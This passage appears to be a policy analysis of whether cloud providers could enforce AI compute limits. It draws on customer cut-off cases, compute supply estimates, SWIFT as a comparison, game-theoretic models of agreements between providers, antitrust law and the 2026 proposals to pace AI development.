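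The New York Times (2021) reported that many large web hosts turned Parler away. It came back with the help of SkySilk, a small provider near Los Angeles, and got other services from a Russian firm and a Seattle one. The Los Angeles Times' *Parler back online after getting boot from Amazon over riot* (2021) dates Parler's return to 15 February, five weeks after AWS suspended it. WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host* reported that the site was still very slow, closed to new users and apparently not working on phones. Apple and Google had also removed the app from their stores, so AWS's decision doesn't account for all the damage. Parler told the court that it faced "extinction", but also admitted that money could compensate for much of the harm. It does not seem to have published a total for its losses.

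Parler then tried to stop depending on outside hosts. It bought Dynascale, a small cloud company with 50,000 square feet of data-centre space, and raised $16 million, according to DCD's *Right-wing social media platform Parler buys cloud services provider*. Its parent company began mass layoffs in 2023 and was defunct by the end of that year. Parler's chief executive under its new owners said nobody could take the platform down again "because we have our own cloud" (quoted in DCD's *Right-wing social media platform Parler buys assets from bankrupt Edgio*).

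Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had weeks of warning before Microsoft cut off some of its cloud services. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that the unit was keeping intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Within days the unit appears to have moved the calls, as much as 8,000 terabytes of data, out of a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a later Guardian report published in the Irish Examiner. Copying that much data over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes about a week. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August and said on 25 September that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

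The delay had a lot to do with what a provider can see. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had examined its own business records, not the customer's content, and that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not reach. When Microsoft finished the review in 2026, neither it nor its outside law firm had looked at the customer's data, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026).

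The Israeli military says it backed everything up before Microsoft cut off Unit 8200 and suffered no harm, though it would probably say so even if it had been harmed (All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit's cloud access*). Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) predicted that the move would take time and effort and might reduce efficiency in the short term. By May 2026, Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, according to estimates in Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Globes adds that the two companies are believed to have signed agreements with Israel that make it hard for them to cancel unilaterally. If so, the units' new providers are much less able to cut them off than Microsoft was.

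Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49 per cent, soon returned to its original provider, Microsoft. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. Microsoft cut off its email and Teams accounts on 22 July, according to sources cited in *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner Nayara takes Microsoft to court over outage* (Verma, 2025). Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the accounts on 30 July, shortly before a hearing. Rediff (2025) dates the cut-off to 28 July, which would make the outage two days long instead of eight. The earlier date is more likely, because Verma reported on 28 July that the accounts had stopped working the previous Tuesday.

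In the meantime Nayara used email from Rediff, an Indian internet company. Rediff could not recover the messages and files Nayara had stored with Microsoft, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Nayara's Digital Tool Access After EU Sanctions*. Nayara also ran its refinery at a lower rate that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The court never ruled on whether Microsoft could apply a European sanction in India, because Nayara withdrew its petition after Microsoft restored its services (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*).

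| Customer | Warning | Interruption | Outcome | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler | Just over a day | Five weeks | Paused, then moved to a small host and later to its own data centres | Much worse service on its return; no total published |
| Unit 8200 | About seven weeks from the first press report | None that the military admits | Moved | Unknown |
| Nayara Energy | None, by its own account | Eight days, or two | Paused, then returned | Stored email and files out of reach |

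Losing a provider's services didn't stop Parler, Unit 8200 or Nayara for good, but all three relied on services that many companies sell. Parler needed ordinary web servers, Unit 8200 relied heavily on storage, and Nayara needed email and office software. A laboratory that loses 100,000 linked AI chips can't replace them at a small hosting company.

After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, The Independent Singapore's *Megaspeed customers may restore AI services within minutes* reported that a shop with a working copy of its chatbot at a second provider could be answering customers again within minutes. A team halfway through training a model would take longer, because it would have to go back to its last saved copy, move its training data (which can take hours or days), and then wait until another provider had enough chips free in one place.

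Having a second provider does not always help. On 19 May 2026 Google Cloud suspended Railway, which hosts software for about three million users, during an automated sweep for abuse. TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* reports that Google lifted the suspension after nine minutes. But Railway's services were down for nearly eight hours, including those on other companies' clouds, because they all depended on one network-control system at Google. Railway has since said it will remove the dependency, so a second suspension would do less damage.

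### Where could a large AI developer go?

Among the alternatives to a provider, another hyperscaler has the most chips. In 2025, when AWS ran short of capacity for Bedrock, its service for running AI models, Epic Games took a $10 million Fortnite project to Google and the oil trader Vitol moved some of its work, according to internal documents described in CNews' *Клиенты облаков Amazon бегут к клиентам из-за нехватки мощностей* (2025). Those customers wanted to run finished models, which is easier to move than training. A laboratory can also add a second hyperscaler on a very large scale. In October 2025 Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of Google's own chips, although Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *Is Amazon’s once-dominant cloud business losing its edge in the AI race?* (2025) called the deal a blow to Amazon. But Anthropic was arranging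 future capacity, and a laboratory that had just lost a cluster would need chips at once. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all short of capacity in late 2026, and if all three enforced the same limit, a laboratory could not avoid it by switching between them.

A neocloud may be more willing to take the customer, but it may deliver late. United Daily News (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, reports that Microsoft came to regret some of its neocloud contracts. Faulty fibre-optic cabling at a Texas site run by IREN, an Australian company, may delay completion by weeks or months, though IREN says it was changing the network at Microsoft's request. Microsoft also cancelled a deal worth about $3 billion with Nscale, a British neocloud, because the data centre's grid connection would come years late. The research firm Gartner thinks four in five neoclouds may merge or close by the end of 2030.

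Microsoft's retreat may help other customers, including barred ones. Microsoft gave up an option on a large block of Nscale capacity in Texas, and Nscale, which lost $1 billion in the first half of 2026, now has to find other tenants or lose billions in future revenue, according to the Financial Times as summarised by The Insider (2026). Nebius's chief executive has said he regards the business from Microsoft and Meta as temporary. Companies in this position have strong reasons not to vet new customers closely. However, new customers would have to compete with Anthropic and Google, which have been buying more of these companies' capacity.

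Foreign providers are only partly outside American law. Those that rent out American chips are subject to the remote access rule, and those in countries such as Malaysia also need American approval to get more of them. A barred developer would do better with a provider that uses non-American chips in a country whose government won't cooperate with the United States. At present that mostly means China, where chips are even scarcer. The developer would also have to trust a foreign company, and possibly a foreign intelligence service, with its model.

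A developer that builds its own data centre doesn't depend on a provider, but it needs land, permits and electricity, which became harder to get in 2026. The Insider reports that residents in ten American states were due to vote in November on at least 41 local measures to delay, ban or further regulate data centres. Several newly elected governors, including the next governor of Texas, want an immediate moratorium. Some companies generate their own power while they wait for a grid connection, but this also requires permission, and Nebius had to pay a $1 million fine in New Jersey for running generators without it. Nscale's main project in West Virginia has met construction delays and protests, even though Nscale needs it for a $45 billion contract with Anthropic. Nobody proposed the moratoria to enforce a compute limit, but they would help enforce one because they protect companies that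 already have a working data centre.

Chips from makers other than Nvidia are the slowest substitute. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are good enough for frontier training, but a developer barred by the hyperscalers would have to ask those same companies for them. AMD sells chips to anyone, subject to export law, and Huawei can supply only a small fraction of what Nvidia does. A developer that changes chips also has to rewrite part of its software.

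A cut-off therefore mainly delays a large developer. The delay may be minutes for a service with spare capacity elsewhere. For a large training run, it probably depends on when the next big block of chips becomes free, which in 2026 meant months. It can be years for a new data centre without a grid connection.

### Are there enough chips outside the largest companies?

On paper there are plenty. The five hyperscalers own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives the total in January 2026 as just over 15 million H100-equivalents. The amount they do not own is then:

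15,000,000 × (1 − 0.71) = 4,350,000

The remaining compute is enough for 43 clusters of 100,000 H100s, each roughly the size at which California's SB 1047 would have applied. A barred developer would need only one cluster, or 2.3 per cent of that compute, to perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

The objection is that most of this compute is not available. Some of it belongs to a few other large companies, and an American law could easily cover those in America. The table excludes the largest known owners. It shows two calculations because Epoch's later total of about 20 million includes chips not yet installed.

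| H100-equivalents (millions) | If the total is 15 | If the total is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the five hyperscalers | 4.35 | 5.80 |
| Less Chinese companies (about 5 per cent) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Less CoreWeave | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Less SpaceX | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Left over | 2.15 | 3.35 |

The rest is scattered among dozens of neoclouds, governments, universities and businesses, and much of it sits in clusters far too small for a frontier training run. Developers can sometimes train one model across separate sites, so a large run on scattered chips is slower and harder but still possible. The chips are also in use, as SemiAnalysis found when it tried to rent a small number in spring 2026.

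A developer can still get chips that are already in use if it pays enough. Renting 100,000 H100s for a year costs about $2.1 billion at the March 2026 contract price. Offering double would add another $2.1 billion, which is a lot for most companies but much less than the $15 billion a year Anthropic may pay SpaceX. Existing tenants have contracts, so the developer would mostly be bidding for capacity as leases ended or new sites opened.

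This is why new chips matter more than the existing stock. If the world's 15 million H100-equivalents tripled in a year, as in Epoch's illustration of future growth, 30 million would be added, and 100,000 would be about 0.3% of that. A limit that covered only today's owners would soon leave many chips uncovered.

How much of the remainder escapes the limit also depends on which governments take part. Nebius has its headquarters in the Netherlands and Nscale in Britain. If the EU and Britain joined an American limit, it would cover their companies' chips too. So 4.35 million is about right for a private arrangement among five companies that nobody else joins, but a broad agreement between governments would leave much less uncovered. Even then, a single uncooperative country with a few per cent of the world's chips could host a run of 10^26 operations.

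### Rules that make it easier to leave

European and British regulators are trying to make customers less dependent on their cloud providers. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, customers can switch providers with no more than two months' notice. The old provider must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. If the European Commission confirms its June 2026 proposal to designate AWS and Azure as gatekeepers, they will have six months to meet further duties under the Digital Markets Act. In Britain, the CMA was still pressing Amazon and Microsoft to do more in October.

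These rules probably do little to help a frontier developer escape a limit. A model with a trillion weights, saved with everything needed to resume training, takes up about 14 terabytes. At 5 cents a gigabyte, a typical American list price for large transfers, moving it costs around $700. Even moving Unit 8200's 8,000 terabytes would cost only $400,000. Long contracts and the shortage of chips elsewhere keep large developers from leaving, and switching rules don't increase the supply of chips. An ordinary business with years of records and hundreds of programs on one cloud has much more to gain from the rules.

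Regulators could also keep access to data separate from access to compute. Nayara's worst problem was losing access to its own files. A provider enforcing a compute limit could shut off a customer's chips but still let it download its stored data, including saved models. This would help customers suspended by mistake recover faster. It would also help those that had broken the limit, but they would still need another cluster to continue training.

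### Governments that want their own clouds

Governments also depend on American providers, and some have decided that this is a risk. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and in May the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped its services to the court, but the court still chose to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German alternative.

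Europe has long wanted its own cloud but has made little progress. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that European providers had 15 per cent of the European cloud market, down from 29 per cent in 2017, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 70 per cent. France and Germany launched Gaia-X in 2020 to reduce dependence on American providers, but it became a body that writes common standards, and the American hyperscalers joined it.

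American companies now sell "sovereign" clouds, which keep data in Europe and employ European staff. Amazon has put one in the German state of Brandenburg. Such a service protects customers from some kinds of interference, but Amazon still owns it, so a sovereign cloud of this kind is still an American provider for the purposes of a compute limit. A 2018 law lets American authorities order an American company to hand over data it controls abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent.

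Public money for AI chips could make more difference. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If all five used Nvidia's B200, which has about 2.3 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100, they would hold the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. That is less than 8 per cent of the 15 million counted in January 2026, and it will be a smaller share of the world's total by the time they open. But a single gigafactory could host a very large training run.

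Whether such a site undermines a limit depends on who set the limit. European developers could more easily defy an American rule that Europe disliked if they had somewhere else to train. If Europe had agreed to the limit, European governments could instruct their own providers directly, without relying on orders from Washington. In both cases the chips would still come mostly from American designers, so the United States could withhold the next generation even after losing control of the provider.

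### How fast does a chokepoint wear away?

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that international networks for payments or data tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user benefits from connecting where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). With a cloud provider, the first would mean demanding logs and the second would mean having accounts suspended. Farrell and Newman also expect states that suffer from this, or fear it, to look for ways around the hub.

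One of their main cases is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries instructions for international payments between banks. More than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries use it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT data from a centre in Virginia. When newspapers revealed this in 2006, European governments objected, and SWIFT opened a data centre in Switzerland so that messages within Europe no longer had to be stored in America. Users stayed with SWIFT, and in 2010 the United States and the EU agreed to let the Treasury keep receiving some of the data.

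SWIFT first shut out a country's banks on a large scale in March 2012, when it disconnected Iranian banks under EU law. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Western politicians called for SWIFT to disconnect Russian banks too, and the Russian central bank began building a messaging system called SPFS. China launched its own payment system, CIPS, in 2015.

Russia therefore had eight years to prepare before the EU excluded several of its largest banks from SWIFT in 2022. By then SPFS could carry payments inside Russia, but few foreign banks had joined. It later grew to more than 500 members, most of them Russian, and in June 2024 the EU banned European companies outside Russia from connecting to it. CIPS has grown much faster and handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024. It still had fewer than 2,000 participants, and many of them used SWIFT to send the messages for CIPS payments.

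The United States' allies did worse when they tried to bypass SWIFT. In 2018 the United States restored sanctions on Iran against European wishes, and SWIFT again cut off some Iranian banks. France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX so that European firms could trade with Iran without moving money across the border. It completed a single transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023. European firms had feared losing their American business if they used it, because avoiding SWIFT did not protect them from the other sanctions.

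Judging by this record, using a chokepoint weakens it slowly. SWIFT was still the main network more than a decade after the first large cut-off, and its rivals mostly serve the countries that had the strongest reason to build them. But the comparison with AI compute is imperfect, and some of the differences could make a chokepoint weaken faster, while others could slow the process.

SPFS struggled abroad because a payment network is of little use until other banks join it. A developer with 100,000 chips, however, can train a model whether or not anyone else uses the same provider. A single customer can therefore replace its provider without waiting for others, as Parler did in five weeks and the Israeli units largely did within about eight months. By this reasoning, a cloud provider's leverage over its customers should weaken faster than SWIFT's.

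Chips take longer to replace than messaging software. The Russian central bank had a first version of SPFS, its financial messaging system, running within a year. China has spent far longer on its chip industry, and Huawei still can't make enough AI chips for its customers. The alternatives to American cloud companies that have opened so far, from the neoclouds to the Johor data centres, were quick to build because their owners could buy Nvidia's chips.

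Threatening to use a chokepoint also weakens it, because the targets start preparing alternatives. Russia began work on SPFS when politicians were only discussing its exclusion from SWIFT, and Unit 8200 moved its data after a newspaper article, before its provider had cut off any service. A government that announces a compute limit long before enforcing it likewise gives developers time to sign with a second supplier or order their own chips. A sudden limit leaves them less time, but it also gives honest customers no chance to adjust.

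## When would rival providers keep to an agreed limit?

A customer can escape one provider's limit only if another provider will serve it. If the large providers all agreed on the same limit, each would have less reason to fear losing customers by enforcing it. But each could profit by secretly serving the customers that the others turned away. An agreement is stable if no party gains by breaking it, given how soon the others would find out and how they would respond.

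With no such agreement to study, the evidence comes from economic theory, legal analysis and proposals that nobody has yet put into practice.

### Why fewer companies find it easier

Economists have studied this problem in cartels, which are groups of rivals that agree to keep prices high. Suppose *n* equal companies sell the same service, and customers buy from whichever is cheapest. If they all charge what a monopolist would, they earn a total profit of π per period, or π/*n* each. A company that secretly undercuts the rest by a cent takes every customer and earns almost all of π for one period. Then the others find out and cut their own prices, and nobody makes a profit again.

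Whether this is worth doing depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar due one period from now. It is lower for an impatient company, and for one that expects the agreement to end soon anyway. A steady income is worth 1/(1 − δ) times one period's payment, so a company keeps to the agreement if:

(π/*n*) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Three companies need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to keep to the limit, and ten need at least 0.90. Cheating triples a company's profit for one period if there are three companies, and multiplies it by ten if there are ten. The cheating company also gives up less with ten companies, losing a tenth of the market's profit in every later period instead of a third.

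A "period" here is the time it takes the other companies to notice cheating. With a discount factor of 0.97 a month, three companies could sustain the agreement even if cheating went unnoticed for 13 months, but ten companies would have to notice it within three months. By this reasoning, it helps that Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive 61 per cent of cloud spending.

The cartel model fits cloud computing only roughly, because it assumes that any one company could serve the whole market. During a chip shortage, no provider has the capacity to take all its rivals' customers, so a provider gains less by cheating than the model predicts. But the same shortage keeps rivals from punishing a cheater by flooding the market.

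### How quickly would the others have to notice?

A provider that breaks a compute limit gains some forbidden business, but not the whole market. The following version of the condition accounts for this, using invented profits as an illustration.

A provider earns *c* a month while it complies and *d* a month while it breaks the limit unnoticed. After *T* months the others find out, and from then on it earns *p* a month. Its profit might fall because the others abandon the limit too, which brings more compute onto the market and lowers prices, or because they stop doing business with it. Complying forever is worth *c*/(1 − δ), while breaking the limit is worth:

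*d*(1 − δ^*T*)/(1 − δ) + *p*δ^*T*/(1 − δ)

Complying is worth at least as much if:

δ^*T* ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *p*)

The numerator is a provider's monthly gain from cheating, and the denominator is how much its monthly profit falls once the other providers know.

Let *c* be $10 million, *d* $14 million and *p* $6 million, so the fraction is 4/8, or 0.5. With a monthly discount factor of 0.97, the provider complies as long as the others would notice cheating within 22 months. If they would take 22 months to notice, cheating has a present value of $330 million, compared with $333 million for complying. If they would take 23 months, the present value of cheating rises to $334 million, and the agreement fails.

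| Situation | *c* | *d* | *p* | Longest detection time at which the provider still complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 14 | 6 | 22 months |
| A provider that is caught finds other customers | 10 | 14 | 9 | 7 months |
| Barred customers offer more | 10 | 18 | 6 | 13 months |
| Both | 10 | 18 | 9 | 3 months |
| Shortage: other customers are plentiful and pay nearly as much as barred ones | 10 | 11 | 9 | 22 months |

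How quickly a breach is detected depends on logging. If providers filed quarterly reports based on billing records, one that rented a customer more chips than the cap allowed would be caught soon enough for every row of the table. A training run split among several companies could stay hidden much longer, as could work a provider does on its own chips.

The gain from cheating depends on how much barred customers will pay. A price like the one in Moonshot's disputed Qingyang contract would put *d* far above *c*.

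How much a cheating provider loses depends on whether it can refill its machines with other customers. If it can, *p* is close to *c* and the other providers' response hardly hurts it. Members also lose little when the agreement collapses if barred customers can already get what they need outside it, because the limit then does little to keep compute scarce. In a shortage, a provider loses less by complying and less by being caught, and in the last row these two effects cancel out.

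A limit can be stable in this sense and still fail to serve its purpose. The prospect of discovery after 22 months might deter a provider that cares about profit. But if the provider cheated anyway, a model that took a month to train would have been in use for well over a year before anyone noticed. If the concern is what a single model could do, cheating needs to be detected within weeks.

### False alarms

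The calculation assumes that the other providers never accuse an honest one. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984), models companies that can't be sure whether a rival has cheated, because they see only the market price and not how much their rivals produce. The price falls if somebody cheats, but also if demand is weak. The companies therefore agree that if the price drops below a set level, they will all produce more for a fixed time and then return to the agreement.

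No company cheats in this model, and all the companies know this, yet price wars break out whenever demand is weak enough. The companies have to respond to low prices, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't.

Rival AI companies could struggle to tell whether the others were keeping to the limit if they had to judge by results. A lab that releases a surprisingly strong model may have used more compute than the limit allowed, or it may have found a better training method.

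Suppose that each month a mistaken accusation has a 2 per cent chance of ending the agreement for good, whether or not anyone has cheated. This has the same effect as lowering the discount factor by 2 per cent, from 0.97 to about 0.95. The longest detection time falls from 22 months to 13 in the starting case, and from seven months to four if a cheat can easily find other customers. Even if everyone complied, the agreement would have about a 70 per cent chance of collapsing within five years.

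In Green and Porter's model, companies punish suspected cheating for a fixed time. This limits the harm when they are mistaken, but it deters cheating less than permanent punishment would. Parties to a compute limit could do better by checking the accused provider's logs before they respond, since good records would help an honest provider as well as expose a dishonest one.

### New rivals, small companies and the prize for winning

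A newcomer that hasn't signed the agreement can serve the customers that members turn away. Its compute adds to the supply on the market and lowers members' profits from complying. If *c* falls from 10 to 8 and nothing else in the starting case changes, the longest detection time drops from 22 months to nine. If the newcomer also takes enough of the barred customers' business to reduce *d* to 12, it drops only to 13 months. SpaceX went from no share of cloud spending to 3 per cent in 2026, which suggests how quickly a newcomer with enough chips can appear.

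Companies also differ in size, and the agreement is stable only if each one earns more by complying than by cheating. In the cartel model, a company with a fraction *s* of the profits needs a discount factor of at least 1 − *s*, so the smallest member is the least reliable. Google receives about 26 per cent of the three largest providers' combined cloud revenue, and it would comply if the others noticed cheating within just under ten months. If CoreWeave joined, it would have about 3 per cent of the four companies' revenue, and the others would have to notice within about one month. The model exaggerates the problem, since CoreWeave could never serve all of Amazon's customers. But a small provider would lose little if the agreement collapsed, and serving one large barred customer could greatly increase its revenue. The members could offer it a bigger quota, but that would loosen the limit.

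Of the changes to the starting case, the most damaging to compliance is a belief that the first company to build a sufficiently advanced AI will win everything. Other providers can't deter a company that expects to win before they respond. In the starting case with detection after seven months, complying is worth $82 million more than cheating. But if cheating also brings a 10 per cent chance of a decisive lead, it becomes more profitable than complying when that lead is worth more than about $820 million, or roughly seven years of the provider's ordinary profit.

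President Trump expressed something like this belief when he rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Many people in AI companies fear the opposite, that whoever gets there first will lose control of the system and everyone will suffer. If all the parties believed that, none would see any value in winning, and a limit would be much easier to keep. But each laboratory may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, so a company can still want to win even if it fears the technology.

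Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the laboratories' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Cooperation becomes possible when the same parties meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's past behaviour, but not if winning a prize would end the contest.

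### Small agreements and shallow ones

The discussion so far assumes that the parties have already signed. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) asked how many countries would sign a treaty that no outside authority could enforce. He found that such treaties tend to attract many members only when they achieve little more than the countries would have achieved separately. When there is much to gain from cooperation, only a few countries join.

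A simpler model than Barrett's shows why. Suppose there are ten providers, and each gives up 1 unit of payoff if it holds back. Each provider's restraint makes the world safer, which benefits all ten, including the one that held back. The size of that benefit determines how many will sign.

| Benefit to each provider when one holds back | Providers that sign | Total gain | Total gain if all ten held back |
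|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 | 7.5 | 25 |
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, three members each receive 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 at a cost of 1, so the agreement is barely worthwhile. If one left, the other two would receive only 0.70 each and would give up as well, so nobody leaves. But a fourth provider has no reason to join, because it already receives 1.05 at no cost and would receive only 1.40 at a cost of 1 if it joined. In the second row, the agreement is worthwhile only if all ten providers sign, so they all do, but the benefit barely exceeds the cost.

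A provider that openly leaves a limit the others keep may earn more than it did as a member. In that case, *p* is greater than *c* in the earlier condition, so the fraction exceeds 1 and even immediate detection wouldn't deter it from leaving. The others could threaten to abandon the limit if anyone leaves, but carrying out the threat would hurt them too. When Barrett treated the treaty as a repeated game, he counted only punishments that countries would be willing to carry out, and this again restricted what a treaty could achieve.

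The theory is less discouraging for compute than for the environmental problems Barrett had in mind. A climate treaty with three members leaves out most of the world's emissions, unless those members are the three largest emitters. Three or five providers could cover more than half of the world's AI compute. But providers outside the agreement would gain the customers that members refused, as well as a safer world.

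### Would such an agreement be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their good and bad effects on competition. They condemn a few kinds "per se", meaning without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and Felstead argues that a joint pause in AI development could also be condemned per se.

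The same reasoning applies even more directly to cloud providers. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed to cap the compute they rent out, they would limit the output of a service they compete to sell, and prices would probably rise. If they agreed to refuse particular customers, those customers could also complain of a boycott.

The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies organise it. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone finds a remedy. If each developer decides alone whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they sign a contract with one another, the risk is high. An intermediate option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead thinks this is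 easier to defend than a joint contract, although one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output. Cloud providers could similarly give their logs to an auditor instead of to one another.

Companies that want a limit to last need firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating. These would also be a plaintiff's best evidence that an agreement existed. This legal risk makes the agreement less stable. If the threat of lawsuits costs each complying provider $1 million a month in the starting case, *c* falls from 10 to 9 and the longest detection time drops from 22 months to 15. The US Justice Department also offers immunity from criminal prosecution to the first cartel member that confesses, so a provider that fears prosecution might leave the agreement by reporting the others.

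Arguing that the limit is for safety may not help. A professional society of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that bidding on price would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defense as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to expect years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general.

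A plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026 over an alleged pact to slow development, according to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). This may be the first such lawsuit. The post credits ChatGPT as its writer, so its legal analysis deserves caution. It describes the claim of harm to consumers as the weakest part of the case, because the alleged pact was so recent.

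Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by early October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

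Some officials doubted that the companies needed an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Its current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern and cited a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which reports these remarks, notes that the policy doesn't necessarily cover agreements on output, release dates or the pace of development. Providers could probably warn each other about a stolen account, but the policy would give them little reassurance if they agreed on a cap.

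Another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives joint research ventures milder antitrust treatment. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* concludes that such laws would only partly protect an agreement to slow development.

A government mandate would remove most of the antitrust problem. If a statute told every provider to stay below a cap, each would be obeying the law, which Felstead considers plainly not a conspiracy. But the law has to require the conduct. In the 1930s a group of American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support prices, and later argued that federal officials had known and gone along with it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that tacit approval gave the companies no immunity, because they hadn't followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. An informal request from the White House would therefore give an agreement among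 providers little protection. A mandate also wouldn't cover promises that went beyond it. If the law set a cap of 100,000 chips per customer and the providers privately agreed on 80,000, they would need a separate defence for the difference.

European law makes a similar distinction. The EU treaties prohibit agreements that limit production, but companies have a defence if national law required their conduct and left them no choice. They have no such defence if a government only encouraged them.

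A mandate also changes providers' incentives, because they can't decline to join and they risk government penalties as well as their rivals' response if they break the limit. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes the passage and objects that heavy regulation would strangle new companies and benefit Anthropic. The objection has some force, since in the cartel model a limit lasts longer when new companies can't enter. A government could reduce the harm by applying the cap only to very large clusters, but if it exempted newcomers entirely, customers barred elsewhere would go to them.

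### Do the 2026 proposals limit compute?

Several proposals to slow or "pace" AI development appeared in 2026, but they focus on the companies that develop models and hardly mention cloud providers.

| Proposal | What it would control | Limit on compute? | Role for cloud providers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Nothing yet; it asks for tools to control the pace | No | No |
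| Amodei's first essay, September | The rate of "unchecked AI progress" | None in its three steps | None in its three steps |
| White House accord, September | Companies' internal safety controls | No | No |
| Amodei's second essay, November | When companies may train or use more capable models | No; it prefers capability thresholds | Only in limits on China's remote access |

The letter, signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, so it sets no limit that anyone could break.

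Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support.

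The White House accord of 29 September is the closest thing to an actual agreement between the companies. The heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the one-page text, and the quoted passages don't mention compute or cloud providers.

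The two largest cloud providers, Microsoft and Amazon, also didn't sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

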